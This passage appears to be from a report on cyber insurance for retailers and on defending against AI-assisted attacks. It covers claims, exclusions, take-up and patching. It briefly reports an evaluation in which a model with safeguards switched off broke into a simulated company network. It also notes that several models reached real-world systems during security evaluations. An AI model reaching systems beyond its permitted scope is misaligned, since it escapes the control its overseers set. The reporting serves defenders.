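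## What cyber insurance pays for and why many retailers have none

A cyber policy usually provides emergency help during an attack and money afterwards. The help can arrive within hours, but the money takes longer and may cover less of a peak-season loss than the retailer expected.

### How a claim proceeds

The retailer first has to notify the insurer, usually through an emergency phone line. It should call before hiring anyone, because many policies pay only for experts the insurer has approved. A shop owner who brings in a local IT firm on Saturday night and calls the insurer on Monday may have to pay for the weekend's work.

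The insurer then puts the retailer in touch with investigators, lawyers and, if the criminals want money, a negotiator. Assured (2025) argues that this help is a large part of a policy's value, since a company's own security staff have probably never faced a ransomware attack. It was especially valuable in November 2026, when some response firms were turning victims away, though the firms on an insurer's list may be busy too.

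Meanwhile the waiting period runs, often for eight to 12 hours, normally counted by the clock rather than in opening hours. A shop that opens from 9am to 7pm loses no sales during a 12-hour wait if criminals lock its systems at 9pm, because the wait ends as the shop opens. If they attack at 9am, the wait covers the whole trading day, and the shop bears that loss itself. Criminals launch most ransomware outside working hours, so the wait may cost a physical shop less than an online one, which also sells in the evening.

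Snape mentions a related term, the qualifying threshold, which is how long an outage must last before the insurer pays for any lost profit. Once an outage passes the threshold, some policies cover lost profit from the first minute. Two policies that both specify 12 hours can therefore pay different amounts.

The retailer then has to prove its loss. Accountants estimate what it would have sold without the attack, then subtract the sales it recovered later and any costs it saved. This is harder in late November than in February. The shop in the earlier example lost £600,000 of gross profit in its peak week, but accountants would put the loss at only £150,000 if they assumed ordinary daily sales. Records from previous Black Fridays would show which figure is right, but a shop in its first year doesn't have them.

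Finally, the insurer subtracts the retention and pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. It may pay part early, but a small shop can still run out of cash while the accountants are working. In *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Helga Munger of the reinsurer Munich Re describes an alternative in which the insurer and the shop agree in advance on a sum for wages and possibly rent, so there is less to prove afterwards. Small businesses told the insurers that paying their staff comes first.

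### The peak-week loss under a £500,000 policy

The example shop's peak-week loss was £750,000, made up of £600,000 in lost profit and £150,000 in extra costs. The table applies a policy with a 12-hour waiting period, a £25,000 retention and a £500,000 limit, and assumes that sales are spread evenly over the day.

| | Ordinary week | Peak week |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | £300,000 | £750,000 |
| Lost profit during the waiting period | −£15,000 | −£60,000 |
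| Retention | −£25,000 | −£25,000 |
| Claim before the limit | £260,000 | £665,000 |
| Insurer's payment | £260,000 | £500,000 |
| Loss left with the retailer | £40,000 | £250,000 |

The insurer pays 87% of the loss in the ordinary week but only 67% in the peak week. The total loss is two and a half times as large in the peak week, but the amount left for the retailer to pay is more than six times as large.

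Most of that difference comes from the limit, which costs the shop £165,000, while the waiting period costs it £60,000. CFC's John Keebler is right to stress the waiting period for short outages. If this shop's website fails for eight hours on Black Friday, the shop loses £40,000 of profit and can't claim any of it. For an outage of several days, a retailer would do better to raise its limit than to shorten its waiting period.

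Many companies probably choose a limit that is too low to cover a serious attack. When Coalition surveyed decision-makers at mid-sized British companies, most thought an attack would cost up to £500,000, and fewer than 10% thought it would cost more than £1 million. A £500,000 limit would cover about $655,000. *NetDiligence's Annual Cyber Claims Study (2025)* covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Among smaller companies that claimed for business interruption, losses from the interruption alone averaged $1.2 million over the five years and $611,000 in 2024. But NetDiligence counts companies with revenue of up to $2 billion as small, so an independent shop would normally lose much less.

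In the same study, the average payout across 176 ransomware claims from retailers was $441,000, and the average incident cost $444,000. This suggests that retailers get nearly all their money back, but the two averages may not cover exactly the same claims, and neither includes losses that a retailer never reported to its insurer. Marks & Spencer recovered only about 23% of its estimated loss. *Only one in five UK CEOs say their cyber insurance will cover* (Hale, 2026) reports that few UK CEOs think their policy would meet the full cost of an attack, so they seem to expect a result closer to Marks & Spencer's.

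Maher says CFC accepts over 99% of claims. Outright refusals therefore seem rare, but the figure doesn't show how much of each loss CFC pays. In the example, the shop still loses £250,000 even though the insurer accepts its claim.

As Molony noted, retailers don't usually buy extra insurance for one weekend. An annual policy already covers Black Friday, and an insurer would be wary of a company that suddenly wants more cover in mid-November, because an intruder might already be in the company's network.

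### What a policy covers and what it leaves out

A full cyber policy generally covers emergency response, restoration of systems and data, business interruption, and claims from customers or business partners whose data the intruder stole. It usually also covers extortion, including a ransom if the insurer agrees to the payment and the law allows it.

Cheaper policies can leave out business interruption, the cover a retailer most needs in November. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, was close to publishing its first model cyber policy for small companies in autumn 2026. According to Hinton, the policy's compulsory core covers incident support, security awareness, system restoration and extortion. Business interruption, data liability and theft of funds are optional extras. With only the core, the example shop could claim at most its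 £150,000 of extra costs, or £125,000 after the retention. That is a sixth of its peak-week loss.

The simpler policy still makes sense for a business that would otherwise buy nothing. A shop that can keep taking cash may value access to a team of experts more than cover for lost profit. But an online retailer that declines the extra cover to save money would leave the larger part of its loss uninsured.

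Business interruption cover also varies between full policies, as the law firm Stewarts notes in *2025 sees sharp rise in cyber insurance claims*. Some insurers pay for sales lost when a retailer switches off its own systems to contain an attack, while others require the retailer to get their consent first, which is hard outside office hours. Marks & Spencer and Ahold Delhaize both switched off systems that the attackers may not have reached.

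Supplier outages cause similar disputes. A policy may cover a failure at the retailer's web host but not at its wholesaler, or may cover only suppliers the retailer has named. Insurers often set a lower limit for these losses, because one failure at a large cloud company could bring claims from thousands of clients at once. If the example shop's policy pays at most £250,000 for supplier outages, the shop would have to bear at least £500,000 of the same five-day loss itself. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet as a whole.

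If a cyberattack shuts down a supermarket's freezers, insurance may not cover the spoiled food, because many cyber policies exclude physical damage and many property policies exclude damage caused by a cyberattack. *Cyber insurance gaps widen as attacks outpace protections* (Livingston, 2026) includes the attacks on supermarket freezers among recent cases that exposed the limits of cyber insurance. A supermarket should therefore ask both its insurers whether they would pay for thawed stock.

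War exclusions are less likely to affect an ordinary retailer. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Extortion by a criminal gang doesn't meet that description. Even if a government was behind the freezer attacks, the loss of freezers in several hundred supermarkets probably wouldn't impair a country that badly. Some insurers use broader exclusions, though.

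A false statement about security is a more realistic danger. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had said it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

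British law is more lenient about honest mistakes. If a retailer carelessly gives a wrong answer, and the insurer would have charged £4,000 instead of £3,000 if the answer had been correct, the insurer can pay only 75% of the claim. It can refuse the whole claim if the retailer lied, or if the insurer would never have offered the policy had it known the truth.

### New wording on AI

Whether a cyber policy pays usually depends on what happened, such as an intruder entering without permission, not on the tools the intruder used. So a retailer with ordinary ransomware cover shouldn't lose its claim because an AI agent carried out the attack.

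Some insurers state explicitly that they cover losses involving AI. In 2024, Coalition added wording confirming that its North American policies cover security failures caused by AI and payments made on instructions given through a deepfake. In December 2025, it added help for companies whose reputation is damaged by a deepfake. The wording on payments is useful where a policy covers only particular kinds of fraud, because an insurer might otherwise argue that an employee who obeyed a fake executive made the payment voluntarily.

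Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI, but mostly outside cyber insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injury, damage and certain other harms to third parties. The exclusions could affect a retailer whose AI-written advertisement defames a competitor, but they would not affect a claim for tills locked in a cyberattack.

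Coverage is less clear when a retailer's own AI agent makes an expensive mistake without any intruder. If a shopping assistant offers every customer a 90% discount, a policy that requires a security breach wouldn't pay. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, but an insurer could argue that the system worked and merely made a bad decision. Few claims have tested any of this.

### How many retailers have cover

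Reuters put cyber insurance take-up at 43% in retail, 81% in financial services and 71% in technology, but didn't give a country, sample size or survey for the figures. They may come from CFC's October survey, which covered companies with revenue below $25 million.

The best official comparison is *DSIT's Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 (2026)*, for which the British government asked 1,051 businesses of all kinds about insurance in late 2025. It found that 47% had some cover against cyber risks, close to the 43% for retailers. Only 10% had a separate cyber policy, and the rest of those with cover had it as part of a wider policy, such as one that also insures the building and the stock.

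| Size of business | Cover within a wider policy | Separate cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 37% | 8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 40% | 15% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 36% | 24% |
| Large (250 or more) | 22% | 32% |

If the 43% figure describes Britain, it almost certainly includes cyber cover within wider policies. That cover can be limited. An add-on with a £50,000 limit would cover at most 7% of the example shop's peak-week loss, but the owner could still truthfully say in a survey that the shop has cyber insurance.

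Some owners may also overestimate what a wider policy includes. *Insurance Age's Survey finds over one-third of SMEs have not renewed standalone cyber cover* reports that, in Coalition's survey of 600 decision-makers, 35% of the companies that had once bought a separate policy no longer had one. Among those that had decided against separate cover, 35% believed that their wider policy was enough. Coalition has a commercial interest because it sells separate policies, but the two types of policy do differ in what they cover.

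In DSIT's survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, even though the interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cybersecurity. Only about 31% said they had none. If the retail figure comes from a similar question, the other 57% may include retailers that weren't sure, some of which may have cover.

Other estimates for Britain range widely. In GlobalData's 2025 survey, reported by *Life Insurance International*, take-up rose with business size, from 13.1% for sole traders to 26.4% for micro firms, 40.1% for small firms and 63% for medium-sized firms. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton found that only 35% of SMEs had no cyber insurance, according to ‘Quit the jargon’ in *Insurance Business*. Munger puts take-up among small businesses in Britain and Europe at 8 to 10%. Her figure seems to count only separate policies, since it matches DSIT's 10%.

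Definitions may also explain why two CFC executives give different figures for the United States. Keebler told an October conference that 20 to 30% of American SMEs buy cyber insurance. Urosevic's *SMEs aren't the problem in cyber uptake* reports Maher's estimate that 30 to 40% of American companies and 10 to 15% of Canadian ones have separate cyber cover. Maher may have been including larger companies.

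The gap in cyber cover between retail and other industries is also uncertain. In a survey by Sophos (2024), 92% of retailers had cover, 52% through a separate policy and 40% within a wider one. That was higher than in financial services (88%) or technology and telecoms (about 81%), the reverse of the order Reuters gave. Sophos surveys companies with at least 100 employees, so larger retailers don't seem to lack cover.

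Company size could account for some of the gap among smaller firms too. Using GlobalData's rates, a group of 80% micro and 20% medium-sized firms would have a take-up of 34%, compared with 56% if the proportions were reversed. If the retailers behind the 43% figure were mostly corner shops and the financial companies were larger, retail would have a lower take-up even if shops bought as much cover as other firms of their size. That effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference between 43% and 81%.

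The share of cyber losses that insurers pay is far smaller than the share of companies with a policy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. This is partly because some companies are uninsured, but also because of low policy limits and losses that no policy covers.

### Why smaller retailers don't buy it

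Businesses without cyber insurance cite lack of awareness more often than price. When DSIT asked 267 uninsured businesses why they had no cover, 39% said they weren't aware of cyber insurance, 34% that it wasn't a budgetary priority, 27% that their leaders weren't interested, and 19% that it was too expensive. Businesses could give more than one reason. In an older CFC survey of 338 SMEs, described in *Insurance Times' CFC Underwriting says the industry ‘must do better’*, 10% believed they couldn't afford it, while 63% said nobody had ever offered it to them.

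Insurance brokers have little reason to offer cyber insurance. Keebler said at the October conference that general brokers earn most of their commission from property and other familiar insurance. A small cyber policy earns them very little, takes time to learn, and exposes them to a lawsuit if their advice is wrong. One broker told Keebler that he had 60 to 90 seconds to present three to five options to a client. Munger says that about half of small businesses report never having been offered cyber cover, and that this share has stayed fairly stable.

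Confusing policies make the problem worse. In CFC's latest survey, 74% of small companies didn't know that cyber insurance covers human error, and 61% didn't know that it includes help with responding to an incident. Insurers also define the same terms differently, so even a broker can struggle to compare two policies. The surveys come from companies that sell policies, though this finding doesn't make those companies look good.

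Some owners think they are too small to attract criminals, which is a less safe assumption as automated phishing and scanning get cheaper. It is still reasonable to think that a serious loss is unlikely. In DSIT's survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, mostly phishing, and only 1% had experienced ransomware. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and 95% cost £4,000 or less. A policy with a £5,000 retention would have paid nothing towards nearly all of these incidents.

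Insurance can still be worth buying because it is meant to pay for the rare loss that a shop couldn't survive. DSIT warns that such losses are hard to measure with a survey of this size. But when past incidents have cost an owner almost nothing, it's understandable that they would rather spend the money elsewhere.

Retailers with thin margins need less business interruption cover because they lose less gross profit when sales stop. Jeske and Shluger's *Retail Cybersecurity* gives margins of around 20% for grocery chains and 40 to 45% for department stores and online retailers. A grocer with the same lost sales as the example shop would lose £300,000 of gross profit in the peak week instead of £600,000. But very little of a shop's margin is left after rent and wages. If the example shop keeps 3% of its sales as final profit, it earns roughly £1.1 million in a year of ordinary trading days,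 and an uninsured peak-week attack would wipe out two thirds of that.

Insurers' security requirements deter other buyers. Jeske and Shluger, who work for the insurer AXIS, advise brokers to show that a retailer has multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring, a segmented network and a backup way of taking payments. Jeske handles large accounts, and insurers ask much less of a corner shop. Still, only 43% of British micro businesses require multi-factor authentication, and 34% of businesses of all sizes have a policy to install security updates within 14 days. Shops with weak security may therefore find insurance hardest to get, even though they need it most.

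Retailers also face less pressure from customers and regulators to buy cyber insurance. A software company often has to show proof of cyber insurance before a large client will sign a contract, and a financial firm answers to a regulator that asks how it would survive an attack. Shoppers don't ask retailers for proof of insurance. Card companies require retailers that accept their cards to protect card data, but not to buy insurance. Pressure from clients and regulators seems a likely reason for the high figures in finance and technology, though none of the surveys tests this directly.

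Retailers that have already been attacked may not want to spend more either. *Most UK Retailers Hit By Cyber Disruption Say They Overspend On Cyber* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 350 British retail executives by Marsh, an insurance broker. Among those whose companies had suffered a major cyber disruption, 64% said they were spending too much on cyber resilience for poor returns, and 14% said too little. The result is more believable because a broker has little to gain from publishing it.

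### Why prices fell while the warnings grew

Cyber insurance became cheaper in 2026. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, reported in September that American prices were still falling, but insurers were paying out a rising share of premiums in claims and were less willing to offer discounts. Hughes (2026), in *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves*, reported similar concerns at the reinsurer Swiss Re.

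Cyber insurance prices fell along with those of other commercial insurance. Marsh's worldwide index of commercial insurance prices dropped 5% in the third quarter of 2026, its ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). British prices fell 8% (Kenning, 2026, *UK commercial softening approaching three year mark*). These figures are averages across many kinds of insurance, so they don't show how much the price of a retailer's cyber policy changed.

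Livingston, by contrast, wrote in November about "rising premiums". Both descriptions can be right, because a rate is the price for a given amount of risk and a premium is the total bill. If the rate falls 5% but a retailer's online sales grow 20%, its premium could still rise 14%. A company that doubles its coverage limit in response to the Marks & Spencer attack will also pay more.

Rates have been falling despite the warning that AI is making attacks more potent. Insurers normally charge more when they expect much larger losses in the coming year, but competition also affects prices, and insurers set them largely from past claims. Low prices in September are therefore weak evidence that insurers had not yet seen heavy losses from AI, and they don't indicate what losses insurers will see in 2027.

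Cheaper cover is an opportunity for small retailers, but a 5% price cut probably won't persuade many uninsured businesses to buy it if four in five of them don't complain about the price.

### Whether insurance encourages ransom payments

Critics of cyber insurance argue that it gives criminals victims who can pay more, and the Interlock group did look for victims' policies before setting its demands. A retailer may also negotiate less hard if its insurer is paying.

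If paying a ransom let the example shop resume trading after two days instead of five, its peak-week loss would be £390,000 plus the ransom. Without insurance, the shop would save money by paying any ransom below £360,000. With the £500,000 policy, it would bear £85,000 of the loss whether the ransom was £50,000 or £150,000, so it would have no financial reason to negotiate a lower ransom.

The insurer would have a strong reason to resist a large ransom, because it would pay the ransom itself. It would owe £500,000 if the shop refused to pay and £305,000 plus the ransom if the shop paid. Paying a ransom above £195,000 would therefore cost the insurer more than refusing, so it could withhold its consent. In this case insurance makes the shop less careful about a small ransom but makes a large one harder to approve. This assumes that paying would save three days, which is optimistic when the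 retailer has to rebuild its systems anyway.

Real negotiations seem to reduce the ransom. In NetDiligence's claims from smaller companies, the average demand rose from $1.6 million in 2020 to $3.1 million in 2024, while the average payment rose from $0.8 million to $1.0 million. The average payment therefore fell from about half of the average demand to about a third. Professional negotiators may explain part of that drop, but criminals may also have learned to open with higher demands, and the companies that paid were not necessarily those that received the largest demands.

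Evidence on how often victims pay is mixed. Only 14% of Coalition's ransomware victims, all of whom had insurance, paid in 2025. Sophos found a much higher rate, 58%, among retailers whose data the attackers encrypted. Jeske and Shluger cite this as 58% of ransomware incidents in retail, up from 32% in 2021, but attackers encrypted data in 48% of attacks, so payments to recover it followed about 28% of all attacks. The argument requires comparing similar victims with and without insurance, and neither company did that.

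Two studies have tried to isolate the effect of insurance on ransom payments. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2023 that they had found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Tom Meurs, a Dutch police researcher, found that among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without. Both findings can be true, since insurance could increase the size of payments without making victims more likely to pay. Insured companies also tend to be larger and richer, which is difficult to adjust for completely.

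Supporters of insurance reply that it prevents attacks from succeeding. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, points out that insurers require basic security from their clients and may add monitoring, alerts and advice. This gives a small shop help that it could not afford to hire. One medium-sized British wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers it had bought a policy mainly because the person responsible was working alone and wanted professional advice.

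It is harder to show that these services reduce losses. Coalition's clients lost less in 2025 than the year before, but companies that buy insurance may already care more about security. The British surveys are also inconclusive. Between the last two, the share of businesses with cover rose only from 45% to 47%. The share requiring a second proof of identity rose from 40% to 47%, but the share of small businesses that assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%. If insurance were the main influence on security, these two practices should have moved in the same direction.

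Falling prices could weaken whatever effect insurance has on retailers' security. An insurer competing for a retailer's business may accept a promise to install better login protection by spring, when a few years earlier it would have insisted on seeing the protection in place first. The retailer is then insured for Black Friday but no harder to break into than before.

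## What retailers can do against faster attacks

Few of the measures that slow an AI-assisted attacker are new. On 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software made for testing a company's defences, in which AI agents look for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without tiring. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency thought good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

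A test published a week later suggests that the basics may soon not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that followed many recommended practices and had no planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke through the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. But no security team was watching, and a configuration mistake gave the model more internal access than AISI had intended. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027, and thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Closing the easy openings should stop most of the attackers of late 2026, but retailers also need to get better at detecting and containing those who get in.

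### Closing software flaws before and during the freeze

A retailer can't patch a system it has forgotten about, so the first job is to list everything that can be reached from the internet. Besides the main website, the list might include security cameras, the site of an old prize draw and a supplier's remote connection to the tills. For each item, the NCSC wants organisations to know whether they can maintain it fast enough, detect suspicious activity on it, and isolate and recover it. KBY Technologies also suggests naming an owner for each.

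Retailers should take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there. This is better than patching because it also protects against flaws that nobody has announced yet. The best evidence that it works comes from the Belgian company Sabcobel, which had few units affected in the second wave of refrigeration attacks after moving most of its customers to a secure connection. Patching also helps, and it stopped every known exploit that the AI agents tried in Beazley Security's September case.

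A retailer that freezes its systems on 15 November should finish its updates by about 8 November, which leaves a week to find faults. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, advised updating equipment at the edge of the network first, then working inwards.

The freeze fits badly with official advice. The NCSC recommends an "update by default" approach with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Checkouts are commercially important but not safety-critical. In December the agency went further and asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A retailer can still keep its freeze, as long as someone has the authority to approve an emergency patch on any day of the season.

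That person may have to choose between installing a patch that could break the checkout and leaving a known flaw open for four weeks. The example shop loses £120,000 of profit for each peak day offline and £750,000 in a peak-week attack. Suppose the patch has a 5% chance of breaking the checkout, and repairs would take a day, or two hours if the shop has kept the old version ready to restore. Suppose also that the chance of a criminal using the flaw to stop the shop trading is 2% a week if criminals are already exploiting it elsewhere, and 0.05% a week if nobody is. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, treating all four weeks as peak season.

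| | Criminals already exploit the flaw | Nobody exploits it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it open for four weeks | £58,000 | £1,500 |
| Patch now, with a day's repair if it fails | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Patch now, with the old version ready | £500 | £500 |

The shop should patch a flaw that is under attack, even if it can't restore the old version quickly. For a flaw with no known attacks, whether to patch or wait depends on whether the shop can restore the old version quickly, which it can practise in October. A shop that waits also has to keep checking CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw overnight.

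Testing the patch for a day on a copy of the checkout might cut the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, waiting that day adds roughly £2,000 to the shop's expected losses. The test reduces expected losses by £4,800 if a fault would take a day to repair, but by only £400 if the shop has the old version ready to restore. A shop that can restore it quickly should therefore test briefly and install the patch early in the morning, when few customers are buying.

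These percentages are invented, and a real shop can only guess at its own. If the patch fails, going back to the old version brings back the flaw, so the shop may have to switch off the affected feature, such as product reviews, until a better patch arrives. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so a shop that patches late should check its logs for signs of one.

### Checking callers and protecting logins

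After the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, two NCSC directors, Ellison and Whitehouse, published advice for retailers in *Incidents impacting retailers*. They urged companies to review how help desks verify employees before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with broad privileges.

The simplest check is to hang up and call the employee back on the number in the company's records, not one the caller provides. If the employee claims to have lost that phone, a manager in the same store can confirm in person who is asking. At three minutes each, 1,000 call-backs would take 50 hours of staff time, but the check doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fake voice. The same check works when a supplier emails new bank details.

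Passkeys protect against imitation login pages like those of the BlackFile group, which capture passwords and one-time codes. With a passkey, the employee types neither. The employee's phone or computer stores a secret key tied to the real website's address and uses it to sign a random message that the site sends at each login. An imitation site has a different address, so the device doesn't use the key there, even if the page looks exactly like the real one.

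The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and other multi-factor authentication elsewhere. Passkeys don't help if the help desk lets a criminal register a new device, so retailers also need the call-back rule. Ellison and Whitehouse give no figures on how many attacks either measure prevents, so the case for both rests on how the deceptions work. That is a reasonable basis for adopting measures this cheap.

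Customers' accounts are harder to protect because every extra step at the checkout may lose the shop a sale. *New cyber guidance for retailers* summarises older NCSC advice, which suggests alternatives to a password alone, including one-time passwords and "magic links", which log a customer in from an email. A shop could ask for the extra step only when somebody logs in from a new device and tries to change the delivery address or spend a gift card balance.

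Finally, retailers can limit the harm from a stolen login by giving each account only the access its user needs. The person who emails the weekly offers to customers doesn't need permission to download the whole customer list. IT staff can use one account for their own email and another for changing systems, so that a single phishing message doesn't compromise both. Ellison and Whitehouse also advise checking that every use of a powerful account is legitimate and watching for unusual logins. Attackers who use AI agents are easier to spot for now. The NCSC finds that the current tools are "noisy", though it warns that future ones may be stealthier.

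### Slowing the spread through the network

A retailer can divide its network so that tills, warehouse systems and office computers communicate only where they have to. A till needs to reach the payment service and the stock database, but it doesn't need to accept connections from a laptop in the marketing department. An intruder on that laptop then has to find another route to the tills, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

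Dividing a network protects it much less if one administrator account works everywhere, so the tills and the backups should each have their own administrator accounts. Dividing a network can also break connections that nobody remembered, so a retailer that hasn't done it by October should probably wait until January.

Ransomware groups attack backups, so retailers should keep at least one copy disconnected from the network, or stored where the usual administrators can't delete it. They should also keep some older copies, since a recent one may contain whatever the intruder installed. Retailers should then test whether staff can restore the systems, and how long it takes. A retailer that restores 10 terabytes of data at 500 gigabytes an hour needs 20 hours before anyone can check that the tills work. Testing in September gives managers time to decide which system to restore first.

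New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise tells organisations to prepare to detect and contain intruders, because new flaws will keep appearing. Containment at night depends on who has permission to act. Suppose a technician at the example shop sees signs of an intruder at 2am on Black Friday, but only the finance director can approve a shutdown, and the director is asleep. If the shop's sales are spread evenly over the day, closing the website until 8am costs £30,000. Acting early could shorten an outage from five days to two, saving £360,000. On these figures, shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of a real intruder is above one in 12. The threshold is lower in practice because few people shop in the middle of the night.

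A technician won't make that decision alone if a false alarm could get them fired. The retailer should agree on the rule in writing beforehand, name a deputy for each holiday, and list which systems to disconnect first. Dividing the network also lets the retailer disconnect only the part under suspicion, which costs less than closing everything.

### Suppliers and connected equipment

A retailer can do little about a supplier's security once the season has begun, but it can reduce what a breach would expose. *Retail attacks put cyber security in the spotlight*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW, recommends listing all suppliers, concentrating on the riskiest and controlling their access to systems. In the earlier example, a retailer sharing data with 40 suppliers had a 33% chance of at least one breach a year. The chance falls to 18% if only 20 of them need to hold data. The retailer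 can also ask suppliers to delete data once the returns period ends, since a delivery company needs an address for a few weeks, not five years of orders.

Larger retailers can demand evidence of a supplier's security, as the NCSC advises. A corner shop doesn't have that influence over its payment company, but it can close former contractors' logins and write down how it would trade for two days if its web host or wholesaler failed.

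Retailers need a separate plan for refrigeration. IntelFusions reports that, according to the American agencies, attackers can get into the controllers by bypassing the login, injecting commands or exploiting weak settings. They may also hide the current temperature from the operator. Taking the controller off the public internet makes all of these attacks harder. Updates help where they exist. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t* describes new software from Copeland and Danfoss for some affected models, but many of the controllers attacked in October were too old to receive updates.

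A cheap thermometer with no network connection is therefore worth having. CISA recommended analogue thermometers for cold stores during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Lamar Johnson of MeriTalk reported. But somebody has to check the thermometer, and the 2026 attacks began around midnight, so a separate battery-powered alarm would protect more food. CISA also asks, in *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain Storage and Dry Ice Operations*, how long a cold store can keep its goods at a safe temperature without its controls. A supermarket that knows it has four hours, for example, can work out whether an engineer would arrive in time.

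### Trading without the usual systems

Maher advises retailers to treat Black Friday as a resilience exercise, which is most useful if they hold a real one beforehand. One evening in October, a store can switch off its tills for an hour and see whether staff can still find prices, take payments and record sales. Staff may discover that the price list exists only on the stock database, or that the spare card readers use the same network as the tills. Paper order forms need to record the customer's name, telephone number and goods, but staff should never write down card numbers.

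If the example shop could make 30% of its usual sales by hand during a five-day outage in peak season, its lost gross profit would fall from £600,000 to £420,000. A two-hour rehearsal for 100 employees at £15 an hour costs £3,000. It pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is more than one in 60, assuming that staff couldn't make those sales without practice and that working by hand adds no other cost. The rehearsal would be just as useful if a bank or web host failed for a reason other than an attack.

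A chain with many stores should rehearse allocating stock as well as running the tills, with head office deciding what to send to each store without computer recommendations. When Marks & Spencer and the Co-op were attacked in 2025, they could still sell food but struggled to allocate stock by hand. According to Hinton, Marsh considers speed of recovery the measure that matters in judging a retailer's spending on resilience, and a rehearsal is one of the few ways to measure that speed without suffering an attack.

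Retailers also need to tell customers what is happening. The NCSC's guidance covers communication before, during and after an incident. A retailer can draft notices about delayed orders and refunds in advance, and it should have a way to send them that doesn't use its normal systems. The person who attacked ASOS sent messages through the company's own app, so a reply there might have looked like another fake.

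### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Williams told Reuters that AI also improves defences, but Reuters printed no example. The NCSC's Dave Chismon is less optimistic, arguing in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker knows at once whether an exploit worked and can try again if it didn't. Defenders often find it hard to tell whether a defence has succeeded, and because they work on systems that people are using, a wrong move can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

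Defenders have had their strongest results in finding flaws before criminals do. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the public while software makers used the models on their own products. Mozilla and Microsoft were soon fixing hundreds of flaws. Martin reported that by 22 September software makers had issued patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders seem to have gained a head start, but the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks only two months later.

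The head start may have been short because the ability is not confined to the best models. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes Australia's cyber agency, ASD, citing research that shows cheap, downloadable models can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries. Honest developers can use these models too, which helps the author of a small plug-in who was never invited to an early-access programme.

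Retailers can also use AI to test their own networks. At AISI's median cost of $168, a search for openings would be cheaper than hiring experts, though someone would still have to interpret and fix what the model found. But Martin notes that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. A retailer should therefore run such a test in spring on a copy of its network, rather than on the live checkout in November.

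Sorting alerts is a promising use of AI because victims, like those in Sophos's cases, often have days to notice an intruder but miss the signs. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports about new threats for human analysts. A mistake in that work wastes an analyst's time but doesn't stop the retailer from trading.

Containment is the hardest to automate, though speed matters most there. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A retailer could let software disconnect an office laptop at 3am by itself, since that does well on all five criteria and at worst inconveniences one employee. Blocking the payment service on Black Friday does badly on most of them, so the software could alert a person to decide. The NCSC is building its own system of defensive AI agents, Cyber Shield, for government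 networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon said that agents cannot yet be relied on for defence. Williams's claim is therefore well supported for finding flaws but much less so for stopping an intruder.

Small retailers will probably be the last to benefit from AI defences. They use software written by others, so when an AI model finds a flaw in it, they benefit only after the maker releases a patch and somebody at the shop installs it. They rarely have a security team whose alerts AI could sort, or anyone to decide whether an automatic shutdown was right. The AI defence they are most likely to have already is the spam filter in their email service, which improves without any effort from them.

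### What a small shop should do first

Attention may be scarcer than money. Travers Smith's *Cyber risks in your supply chain* cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of British retail and wholesale businesses called cyber security a low priority, compared with 27% of all businesses. An independent shop with 15 employees could do the following in order, and the first four steps cost little more than a day's work and a spare hard drive:

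1. Turn on automatic updates for the website, its plug-ins and every computer, delete plug-ins that nobody uses, and take equipment such as cameras off the public internet.
2. Put a passkey or a second proof of identity on the email, website, bank and payment accounts. Email comes first, because a criminal who controls it can reset the other passwords.
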